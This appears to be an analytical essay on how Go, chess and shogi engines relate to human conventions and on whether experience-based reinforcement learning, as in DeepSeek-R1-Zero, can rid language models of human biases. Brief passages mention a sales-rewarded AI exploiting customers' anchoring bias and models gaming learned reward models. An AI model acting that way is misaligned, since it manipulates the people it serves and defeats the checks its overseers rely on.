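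At 47 hours, AlphaGo Zero favoured a 3-3 invasion joseki that professionals already used, so it had converged with human players. Only the later variation was new. AlphaGo Zero was stronger by the time it favoured that variation, which is some reason to think the variation was better, but it may have been only as good as the earlier sequence. Silver and colleagues report how often AlphaGo Zero played the sequences but do not estimate how much each one gained or lost. Their timeline also comes from a single training run.

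### Corner sequences that fell out of use

Professionals changed their joseki, the standard corner patterns, soon after strong programs became available. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. They counted only the first corner where a fight took place, because stones already on the board affect play in later corners, and this gave them 80,952 patterns. They compared the years before and after February 2017, when Leela became the first strong engine that professionals could use themselves.

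The five most popular patterns of the earlier period quickly became rare. The most popular pattern of the later period rose from a share of about 0% before 2017 to 18.7%. Four of the five leading patterns after 2017 had been rare before, but the other had already been in regular use.

Variety fell sharply at the same time. The four most common patterns had together made up about 8–13% of the total for 15 years, but their share rose to as much as 37%. Choi and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares, which rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. That is equivalent to going from about 200 equally common patterns to 20.

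A pattern can fall out of use without being bad. Players may avoid it because opponents have prepared for it, because they follow the strongest professionals, or because an engine rates another pattern a fraction of a point higher. If professionals had dropped only the patterns that lost games, the fall from 200 to 20 would mean that very few of the original patterns were harmless. It seems more likely that they dropped good patterns along with the bad ones.

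Choi and colleagues have evidence that the old joseki contained errors. Since a joseki is meant to be fair, they measured how much the engine's estimate varied over the moves of each pattern. Large swings mean that one of the players keeps making mistakes. The new patterns were much better balanced than the old ones. But this is a comparison between groups of patterns, so some of the old joseki may have lost several points and others almost nothing. A player who gave up a joseki that lost almost nothing only changed style.

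The data don't cover every change in corner play either. Choi and colleagues excluded sequences in which one player made two moves in a row in the corner. If professionals learned from engines to leave a corner earlier and play elsewhere, much of that change would be missing from the study's figures.

### Whether professional moves got better

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran the most extensive test of move quality in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They examined 5.86 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo to score each move at 100 minus the number of percentage points by which it lowered the player's estimated chance of winning, so a move that lowered it by three points scored 97.

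Quality changed little between 1950 and 2016 and then rose clearly. To find out whether new ideas contributed to the rise, Shin and colleagues identified the first novel move of each game, meaning the move that took the game outside every earlier sequence in the data. They then estimated the quality of novel moves and of all other moves before and after superhuman programs arrived, while holding the player and the move number constant. Their coefficients give these differences, in percentage points:

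| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other moves | 0 (baseline) | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| First novel move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |

An improvement of 0.60 percentage points in winning chance per move is small, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so it adds up to roughly 18 points against an opponent who hasn't improved. By KataGo's estimate, then, the old way of playing the opening carried a real disadvantage, spread over many moves.

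The figures for novel moves also lend some support to convention. Before 2016, a player who left the known sequences lost 0.61 points more on that move than on others, so following convention was better on average than improvising. After 2016 the gap shrank to 0.09 points, which made novel moves almost as good as the rest, but not better. The title's emphasis on novelty fits how much novel moves improved rather than how good they became.

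Players could have produced much of this by memorising the engine's moves, so Shin and colleagues tested that explanation. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the rest showed a similar improvement when analysed separately. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21, and it rose in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's line. The researchers then added 600,000 engine moves to the data as if someone had played them before 2016. If professionals had only been copying, many of their novel moves would no longer have counted as novel, but the trend in novelty hardly changed. Memorisation may have helped, but it can't be the only cause, and players seem to have revised some of their general judgements as well.

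Other studies find the same direction of change:

- Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analysed 749,190 moves and found the largest improvement early in the game, together with closer agreement with the engine.
- *PGD* (2022), which presents a large dataset of professional games, reports that matches with the engine's moves increased steeply after 2016 in the first 50 moves and much less after that. The average loss per move fell both in winning chance and in points.

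These comparisons are all over time, and none includes a control group of professionals without access to engines. Shin and colleagues therefore leave open whether the programs caused the new moves and whether the new moves caused the higher quality. The timing suggests that engines played a part. In their 2020 study, Shin and colleagues separated the period from March 2016, when professionals could see only AlphaGo's moves, from the period after October 2017, when open-source programs also showed them winning chances and likely continuations. They found no meaningful improvement in the first period and a clear one in the second. Seeing a strong program's unusual moves was apparently not enough for professionals to work out which of their own habits were wrong.

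### The engine as judge

One objection to these results is that researchers use KataGo to grade professionals who train with KataGo and similar programs. A move that matches the engine's choice gets a perfect score by definition, so higher scores could mean that players have learned to copy the engine, including any errors it makes. The same circularity affects the balance of the new joseki, many of which players chose because engines rated them well.

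Shin and colleagues justify the method by the engine's strength. They argue that a judge no better than the players would have no authority over their moves, whereas a superhuman program can compare a human move with a better one. The program's estimates also have an outside check, because self-play training corrects them against the results of finished games. If engines were badly wrong about the opening, professionals should be able to exploit this and beat them.

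This reply is good where the engine finds a large loss, but weaker where the loss is small. A program can misjudge an opening by a point and still win, because it outplays people later. Excluding the moves that match the engine's doesn't solve the problem either, since the same engine evaluates the rest.

A second engine would help if it made different errors. Cerioli and colleagues compared KataGo with Leela Zero in 50 positions from AlphaGo's games against professionals, and found that the two programs' forecasts of who would control each empty point mostly correlated at between 0.70 and 0.98. But this compares territory forecasts, not judgments of individual moves, and both programs learned through self-play, so they could share a mistake that comes from that method.

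Results of games between professionals can't easily settle the matter. Each game has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate stays at 50% even if the whole profession improves. A better test would have strong programs finish many games from the position after an old joseki and many from the position after a new one. The rules would then determine the winner, rather than an estimate. Small disadvantages would still take many games to detect. With win rates near 50%, it takes about 20,000 games from each position before a difference of one percentage point is twice its standard error.

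Even then, the result would apply to very strong players. A joseki that loses a point between engines may lose nothing between people who can't find the punishing reply, and it may even help a player who knows it better than the opponent does. So an old convention can have been a sensible choice for the people who followed it, even if it is an error under perfect play.

### Changes of style before and after AlphaGo

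Professional play has also changed on measures that have little to do with quality. Cerioli and colleagues measured strategic tension, the degree to which the fate of one part of the board depends on others. KataGo forecasts who will control each point, and the researchers add a stone at a random place and record how the forecasts change. They link groups of stones and disputed areas whose forecasts change together, with stronger links between neighbours. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths, which is high when one move can affect many areas at once. The tension load for a set of games is the average tension summed over the first 200 moves.

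In professional games the load was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its earlier level. Modern professionals leave more conflicts unresolved than their predecessors did, as engines do. But they also place their stones slightly closer to the previous move than players did before 2016, and more often in contact with enemy stones, whereas programs in computer tournaments tend to do the opposite.

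In AlphaGo's games against professionals, changes in tension had little connection with changes in the chance of winning, so higher tension doesn't mean better play. Among human players, tension falls with rank from novices to strong amateurs, so a general gain in skill should have lowered professionals' tension. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals adopted a distinct style rather than simply playing better in the traditional sense. The comparison with amateurs supports this only partly, because beginners' tension comes from clumsy close-range fights, while professionals' tension comes from coordination across the board.

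The timing of the change also complicates the idea that people learned the new style from machines. Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise began around the time of early tree search programs such as Crazy Stone. But those programs could beat top professionals only with a handicap of four or five stones, so professionals had little reason to imitate them. Human players may well have produced the first part of the rise on their own.

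It also came without any clear gain in quality. Shin and colleagues found that the quality of professional opening moves stayed roughly flat until 2016, eight years after the tension load had started to rise. The two studies used different games, and Shin and colleagues covered only the first 60 moves, compared with 200 in the other study, so they could have missed improvements later in the game. In the opening, though, professionals seem to have changed how they played during those years without making fewer mistakes.

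## What AlphaZero kept and changed in chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero's joseki timeline comes from a single training run, so it can't show whether a human convention reappeared because Go favours it or by chance. Chess allows a better test because DeepMind trained AlphaZero on it several times from different random weights. Researchers compared the runs with each other and with five centuries of human games. They also searched the network for ideas chess players use, such as king safety.

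### Openings AlphaZero found by itself

Chess players have named and studied the main openings for centuries. In their preprint on chess and shogi, Silver and colleagues examined the 12 openings that people had played more than 100,000 times each in an online database. AlphaZero found all 12 without human examples and played each frequently during its self-play training.

Chance can't explain this for the longer openings. The Ruy Lopez, for example, consists of five particular moves, three by White and two by Black. With about 25 legal moves at each turn, random play would produce those moves in order about once in 10 million games.

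The list of 12 favours agreement between AlphaZero and people, because it starts from what people play. A list of the openings AlphaZero played most often, with their frequency in human games, would also show openings that people neglect. Silver and colleagues also had AlphaZero play 100 games against the chess program Stockfish from each of the 12 openings, and report that it won convincingly from all of them. These wins show that AlphaZero could handle the positions, but not that the openings are good, since a much stronger player can win from a mediocre opening too.

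McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tracked the network's opening preferences through a million training steps. For the first 25,000 steps, the network gave White's 20 possible first moves roughly equal probability. It then quickly came to favour moving a pawn to one of two central squares, e4 or d4 (written 1.e4 and 1.d4). Both moves have long been popular with people. The change to 1.e4 took about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training.

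Black's replies to 1.e4 changed in the same period. Four of the 20 possible replies (1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6) begin well-known human defences. An untrained network gives these four a combined probability of 20%. By 60,000 training steps, this had risen to 80%.

AlphaZero also took up some moves only briefly. After 1.e4 e5, it began to favour both 2.d4 and 2.Nf3, but soon dropped 2.d4 and kept 2.Nf3, which is also the usual human choice. AlphaZero may therefore have later rejected an opening that it played often at one stage of training.

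### Searching the network for human concepts

Two players can choose the same move for different reasons, so McGrath and colleagues also examined how the network represents a position. They defined a concept as any function that turns a chess position into a number. A concept can be as simple as whether a player still has both bishops, or it can combine many features, as mobility does in scoring how freely the pieces can move. They wrote 116 of these functions themselves and took many others from Stockfish 8, whose programmers had written human chess knowledge into its evaluation.

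AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 successive layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers called activations. For each concept, McGrath and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple formula that tries to calculate the concept's value from the activations of one layer:

predicted value = **w** · **z** + *b*

Here **z** is the list of activations, **w** is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. A penalty keeps most of the weights at or near zero, so that the probe can't compute a complicated concept itself. The researchers trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They repeated this for every layer and for versions of the network from different stages of training, to record when each concept appeared and in which layer.

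For concepts with a range of values, the score is

*r*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. The probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position scored close to 0 early in the network's training, but after 64,000 steps it scored above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. Many other concepts became easier to decode from about 32,000 steps, around the time the network adopted the standard openings. A second training run gave very similar results.

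Probes could decode, among other concepts, whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move. The network therefore seems to compute at least one move ahead before any tree search begins.

Probes did not find every human concept. For instance, they scored poorly on the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop, which players learn to watch. Probes for threats and for material imbalance (differences in the types of pieces each side has) worked best in the early layers and much worse in later ones. The network may use this information for intermediate calculations and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

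Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, which fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. A network can evidently encode human concepts early in its computation without representing its final decision in those terms.

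Probe scores can overstate or understate how well a network represents a concept. A probe may score well by detecting something that merely tends to accompany the concept, and McGrath and colleagues stress that they measured correlation, not whether the network uses the concept to choose moves. A probe may also score poorly because it misses information the network has. If the network marks a threat at whichever square it occurs, the information is spread over the board, and a probe with few non-zero weights will miss part of it.

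Some mismatches also have little to do with chess judgement. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 where it was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can leave out such a capture because its search will examine it. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange of pieces, so its network has to account for how the exchange will end.

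### Material first, king safety later

To find out which concepts matter to AlphaZero's judgement, McGrath and colleagues tried to reproduce the network's value estimate from human concepts alone. They began with material, the pieces each side has left. Beginners learn that a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The researchers fitted the formula

estimated value = tanh(*w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₅*d*₅ + *b*)

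where each *d* is one side's lead in a type of piece, each *w* is the weight of that piece, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. After about 128,000 steps, the weights had come close to the conventional piece values, although nobody had given AlphaZero any values for the pieces.

The team then repeated the exercise with six broader concepts from Stockfish. Material began to predict the network's evaluation at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important from about 32,000 steps. Space, which measures the safe room behind a player's front line, came late and never had much weight.

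Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and one of the study's authors, reached a similar conclusion by watching games. He received random samples of 100 games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training and described the differences before seeing the other results. In his view, the version from 16,000 steps valued the pieces only crudely and lost material in bad exchanges, while the version from 32,000 steps valued them well. The 64,000-step version handled attacks on the king better. By 128,000 steps, the program often evaluated correctly which attacks would fail. It sometimes accepted pieces that the 64,000-step version had sacrificed, defended well and won.

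Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, the short forcing sequences that win material or give checkmate, before it learned positional play, which aims at smaller and more lasting advantages. McGrath and colleagues tested this with games that started from either tactical or positional openings:

| Versions compared | Later version's Elo lead, tactical openings | Later version's Elo lead, positional openings |
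|---|---|---|
| 64,000 steps against 32,000 | 365 | 343 |
| 128,000 steps against 64,000 | 152 | 123 |

The differences are small, and McGrath and colleagues call them only circumstantial evidence. Draws may account for part of them, because frequent draws reduce the Elo gap between two players. When the two later versions played each other, they drew 58% of games from positional openings and 34% from tactical ones.

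Human beginners also learn about material first, but AlphaZero may have done so for a different reason. Early in training, it assigns nearly equal probabilities to all moves, so its search spreads over many lines and can't go far along any of them. A shallow search can detect an imminent capture but not an advantage that takes 20 moves to matter.

### First moves in human history and in training

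AlphaZero arrived at familiar openings differently from human players. Most of the earliest recorded games begin with 1.e4. Later players also adopted 1.d4, and then more flexible first moves such as 1.c4 and 1.Nf3. AlphaZero started with every move equally likely and discarded most of them.

McGrath and colleagues measured this with entropy, which describes how widely choices are spread:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

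Here *p* is the share of each first move, and the result is in bits. If everyone plays the same move, the entropy is 0. If all 20 moves are equally common, it is log₂ 20, or 4.32, the highest possible value. Raising 2 to the power *H* gives the number of equally common moves that would have the same entropy.

| First moves by White | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equally common moves |
|---|---|---|
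| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, three runs | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 |

The opposite directions are weaker evidence about chess than they seem. AlphaZero's entropy started at the maximum and could only fall, while human entropy started near the minimum and had little room to fall. The human figure is also uncertain, because only 135 recorded games were available for the four centuries before 1800.

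AlphaZero's network gives some probability even to poor first moves because it learned from self-play games that included exploration noise and randomly drawn early moves. The final figures therefore also don't show that AlphaZero rates about seven first moves as good where grandmasters rate about four.

Noise makes up a quarter of AlphaZero's priors at the current position. Suppose a program chooses between two first moves with equal probability, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If a quarter of its choices were instead spread evenly over all 20 possible first moves, the entropy would rise to about 2.5 bits. The real effect must be smaller, because the search rejects many of the moves that the noise adds, but it could account for much of the gap between AlphaZero and the grandmasters.

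### The Berlin defence and the effect of chance

The Ruy Lopez is the opening 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, in which White's bishop attacks a knight. Black's traditional reply is 3...a6, a pawn move that challenges the bishop. The main alternative is the Berlin defence, 3...Nf6, which brings out the other knight. Players long considered the Berlin slightly worse for Black, until Kramnik championed it at the highest level and it became fashionable.

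McGrath and colleagues compared the final preferences of four training runs that differed only in their random starting point:

| Training run | 3...Nf6 (Berlin defence) | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

AlphaZero's four training runs together neither confirm the traditional preference for 3...a6 nor show that it was a mistake. Run 1 alone would have appeared to confirm the preference, and Run 2 alone would have appeared to correct it. McGrath and colleagues consider the two moves about equally good in theory, so they are not surprised that training could settle on either.

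McGrath and colleagues don't explain why each run came to prefer one of two equally good moves so strongly. Small differences in evaluation can accumulate, because every search starts from priors that the network learned from earlier searches. If each update shifted the odds by 1% towards the same move, an even split would become 46 to 1, the ratio in Run 2, after about 385 updates. Each run made about 1,000 updates to the network that played the training games. The early difference could come from a few lucky wins, or from the network becoming good at one line before the other.

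A high probability is poor evidence that a move is better than its alternatives. The network in Run 2 gave the Berlin 46 times the probability of 3...a6, although the choice between them makes little difference to the result.

Human players made a similar choice, but they also believed that the Berlin was worse. They seem to have been wrong, although playing 3...a6 for that reason probably lost them few games. They were slow to recognise the Berlin's merits. The four runs had no tradition to influence them, and two settled on the Berlin while the other two settled on 3...a6.

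### Ideas beyond human chess knowledge

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to test. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, therefore looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people may lack. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, explains that people who look for patterns in AlphaZero's games still interpret them through existing human knowledge.

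Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations. To find candidates, they compared the lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior lines from the same position, and looked for directions that separated the two. They kept a concept only if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones and could be taught, meaning that a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero chose better moves in new positions after training on examples of it.

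Four top grandmasters then took part in a three-phase study. They chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and then chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better in the last phase than in the first, so strong players could learn at least some of what AlphaZero had learned beyond ordinary human practice.

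Four grandmasters are too few to estimate how much other players would gain. All four studied AlphaZero's choices, so there was no comparison group to show how much they would have improved just by getting used to the exercise. The correct answer was also defined as AlphaZero's move, so a higher score shows that a grandmaster had become better at finding AlphaZero's moves, which is not quite the same as becoming better at chess.

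Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero often uses familiar ideas but prioritises them differently, and that general principles restrict it less than they restrict people. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, who analysed AlphaZero's games in their book *Game Changer* (2019), thought that AlphaZero judged imbalances between the two sides' pieces differently from Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues found some support for this inside the network, because Stockfish's measure of imbalance became harder to decode from the later layers as training went on.

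This is compatible with the conventional piece values, which are averages over many positions. A player can accept them and still give up a rook for a bishop when the bishop is unusually strong. AlphaZero seems to have kept the average values but departed from some human habits about when to give up material.

### Shogi

Shogi tests the method on a game with a larger board, where a player can put captured pieces back into play as their own. Silver and colleagues matched AlphaZero against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, and against Stockfish in chess, with one minute per move:

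| Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | AlphaZero's score | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess) | 28 | 72 | 0 | 64% | about 100 |
| Elmo (shogi) | 90 | 2 | 8 | 91% | about 400 |

Draws are common in top-level chess and keep scores close to 50%, so AlphaZero's larger lead in shogi doesn't necessarily mean that human shogi knowledge was further from the truth. The programs also differed in more than their source of knowledge. Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero 80,000, and AlphaZero ran on specialised processors. We therefore can't tell from AlphaZero's wins which of the human ideas built into its opponents were mistaken, if any were.

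The shogi match shows that a program can surpass the champion without learning from human games. But the preprint analyzes openings only in chess, so it doesn't show whether AlphaZero rediscovered the standard ways of arranging shogi pieces around the king.

### Which conventions the game seems to impose

If a convention follows from the rules of a game, learners should arrive at it from different starting points. Piece values are the clearest case in chess. A queen can reach far more squares than a pawn, and a player who trades a queen for a pawn will usually lose, so both human players and self-play systems learn to avoid the trade. The same reasoning applies to king safety, because checkmate ends the game. The main central first moves and the four common replies to 1.e4 also seem to follow from the rules, although the evidence is only that the network prefers them, since it doesn't include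 a measurement of how much other moves lose.

The choice between 3...a6 and the Berlin fails this test because the four runs split evenly between them. The near-universal use of 1.e4 in early recorded games also fails, because AlphaZero never went through a period when it played almost nothing else, and human players later gave up the habit.

All the training runs used the same network design, search and settings, so a preference they share could come from the way AlphaZero learns rather than from chess itself. Human players are a more independent comparison, because they learned from teachers, books and their own games and could calculate only a tiny fraction of the positions AlphaZero examined. They reached roughly the same piece values, which is better evidence that those values come from the game itself than another AlphaZero run would be.

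## The case that learning from experience will free language models of human biases

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, thinks the lesson of Go and chess applies to AI in general. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that systems trained mainly on human data will stay close to the limits of human knowledge, and that systems can pass those limits by learning from the results of their own actions.

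Most of the essay is about how capable AI can become, but in one passage Silver and Sutton say that a system that learns to imitate human thinking may inherit its "flawed assumptions or inherent biases". In their example, a model trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event by spirits, one from 1,000 years ago by God, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their ideas. They argue that an AI system that can't do this will only repeat what people already believe.

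The argument has four premises:

1. A system that only imitates people can become competent at many tasks, but in most important fields it is unlikely to become much better than people.
2. Human ratings impose a similar limit, because raters mark down good answers whose merits they don't see.
3. Rewards can come from the world instead, through measurements of what an action led to.
4. A system can gather so much of this experience that it outweighs the human data it started from.

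If all four are true, a system should be able to discover which of its inherited beliefs are wrong and drop them.

The claim about imitation is stronger for bias than for ability. Suppose 100 people guess the height of a 50-metre tower. If their errors are independent, the average guess will probably be close to 50, so a system that learned the average would guess more accurately than most of the people it learned from. But if everyone has just heard the number 200 and guesses 10 metres too high because of it, the average is also 10 metres too high. Combining many people's judgements cancels independent errors but not shared ones such as cognitive biases.

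The example from the history of physics is less convincing because it is about false theories, and anchoring is not a theory that someone could refute. The scientists who replaced the old physics were presumably as prone to anchoring as their predecessors, so experiments can correct people's conclusions without changing their habits of thought. People also learn from experience all their lives and still show anchoring, likely in part because they seldom find out how far off an estimate was, or why. Experience should therefore remove a bias only where the feedback penalises it.

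### Rewards that come from the world

Silver and Sutton call a reward grounded if it measures the consequences of an action. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. Today's language models often learn from an expert who judges a piece of advice before anyone has followed it. People can still supply a grounded reward by reporting what happened to them. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

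The essay's list of possible rewards also includes likes, sales and profit. These measure real events, but the events are human choices and reflect human biases. A system rewarded for likes gains by telling people what they already believe. A system rewarded for sales might discover that customers pay more after seeing a high "original" price. It would then be using anchoring bias against its customers, though it need not have the bias itself.

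Someone also has to choose the reward. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that combines measurements according to the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's satisfaction would correct the combination over time. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of learning. But the reward would still ultimately depend on human judgement, so a user delighted by rapid weight loss could push the reward towards it even if it is unhealthy. Silver and Sutton accept that there is no guarantee of getting the reward exactly right.

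### Whether experience outweighs the starting point

The essay's main example for the claim about quantity is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language a computer can check. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

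The ratio of 1,000 to 1 doesn't measure how much human influence remains, because the human proofs affect which proofs the program finds first, and it learns from those. The checker also corrects only some habits. It rejects every proof with a false step, so a habit of making false steps should disappear quickly. But a preference for one of two equally good techniques could survive all 100 million proofs, just as an AlphaZero search returns two equally good moves in the same proportion as the network already favoured them.

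### Doing without human data altogether

Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to avoid the problem of the starting point by starting without human data. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital's announcement that it is backing the company, Huang and Lin describe a system with no pretraining or imitation. It is meant to learn everything from the consequences of its own actions in "a world built to teach it".

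Huang and Lin overstate what removing human data achieved when they use AlphaGo's history to support the plan. They credit the removal of human pretraining with a rise from about 3,700 Elo points to more than 5,000, roughly the difference between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. But AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, had already made more than three quarters of that gain.

Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Four of the six people it later named as cofounders had worked with Silver at DeepMind. According to *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch, Ineffable had published no paper, demonstration or benchmark score, and its computing cluster had started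 running only in June. FutureSearch's median forecast for a first public result is February 2028, most likely in games or simulated environments.

That result may be weak evidence about language models. FutureSearch quotes Silver as saying that language, video and code are already "in good hands", which suggests that he doesn't intend to compete there. Huang and Lin say that such a system could rediscover language. But to speak English, it would have to learn from people or their writing, and it probably couldn't do that without also learning some of what English speakers believe.

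Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build systems that never stop learning. According to the summary of Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a system must keep correcting its approximations. This is a problem for developers who hope to rid language models of human biases by training them on text that other models wrote. It may also be a problem for Silver, if Ineffable's system learns mainly in simulations. The joint essay is milder and objects only to static ways of generating data, which a system outgrows as it improves. That objection doesn't apply to self-play, because the opponent improves too.

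Someone can therefore believe in learning from experience and still expect today's language models to keep their biases. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Silver considers these models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge, while many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, think they can still improve a great deal. In 2025 Silver and Sutton were more hopeful about a mixed approach. They wrote that language models might already have begun the change to learning from experience, and gave the work of the Chinese company DeepSeek as one example.

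### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the closest to AlphaGo Zero among well-documented language models. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, directly with reinforcement learning, skipping the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. Their reasons resemble Silver's. They write that reliance on human reasoning examples "introduces cognitive biases" and keeps a model from finding better ways to reason that people don't use.

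R1-Zero did not start from scratch, because its base model had learned from text that included people's explanations of how they solved problems. Leaving worked solutions out of the later training removed one way for the model to pick up human habits, but it could already have picked them up in pretraining.

The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a verifiably correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. Neither part depended on how the model reasoned. Guo and colleagues chose not to use a neural network to score the reasoning, because models learn to exploit the weaknesses of such a network.

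#### The group-relative update

For each question the model writes 16 answers, and training compares them with each other. The method is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. If answer *i* receives the reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose that all 16 answers use the required format, so that this part of the reward cancels out, and that 4 are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. A correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, about +1.73, and a wrong one has −0.25 / 0.43, about −0.58. Other groups give these values:

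| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a large effect. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

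For each answer, the full objective is

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*) − β*D*

ρ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so raising a good answer's probability beyond that range in one update does not improve the objective. *D* measures how far the model has moved from a reference model. The penalty on this distance had a weight, β, of only 0.001, and Guo and colleagues replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the model's departure from its human-trained starting point but did not prevent it.

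This is closer to the original AlphaGo's self-play step than to AlphaGo Zero's training loop. The self-play step also learned only from final results, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned from search results at every move. R1-Zero gets one score for a whole answer, which may run to thousands of words.

The update also explains why R1-Zero needed a pretrained model. In Go one of the two players always wins, so even random play produces both good and bad examples. A language model with random weights would write meaningless characters, so every answer would be wrong and all the advantages would be zero. Even a model that guessed random whole numbers from 0 to 999, the range of answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), would get at least one of its 16 answers right on only about 1.6% of questions. A model that answers a question correctly 15.6% of the time has about a 93%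 chance of getting at least one of 16 answers right.

The same arithmetic shows when this kind of training could remove a bias. Suppose a mathematics problem contains an irrelevant number, and the model uses it in 12 of 16 answers and gets only those 12 wrong. The other four answers each have an advantage of +1.73, so training weakens the habit of using the number. Training can't weaken the habit if the number distorts all 16 answers, or if using it doesn't affect whether an answer is correct.

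#### Results

The model wrote 512 answers to 32 questions in each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. That is slightly more than the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, far above the average for people who take the exam. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. The model also began to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches.

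Guo and colleagues then built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, whose more human start allows a rough comparison with the first. They started from the same base model but first trained it on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning, further training on selected examples that included tasks such as writing, and a final round of reinforcement learning that also used preference rewards.

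| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after human-like examples | R1 after its first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese high school mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
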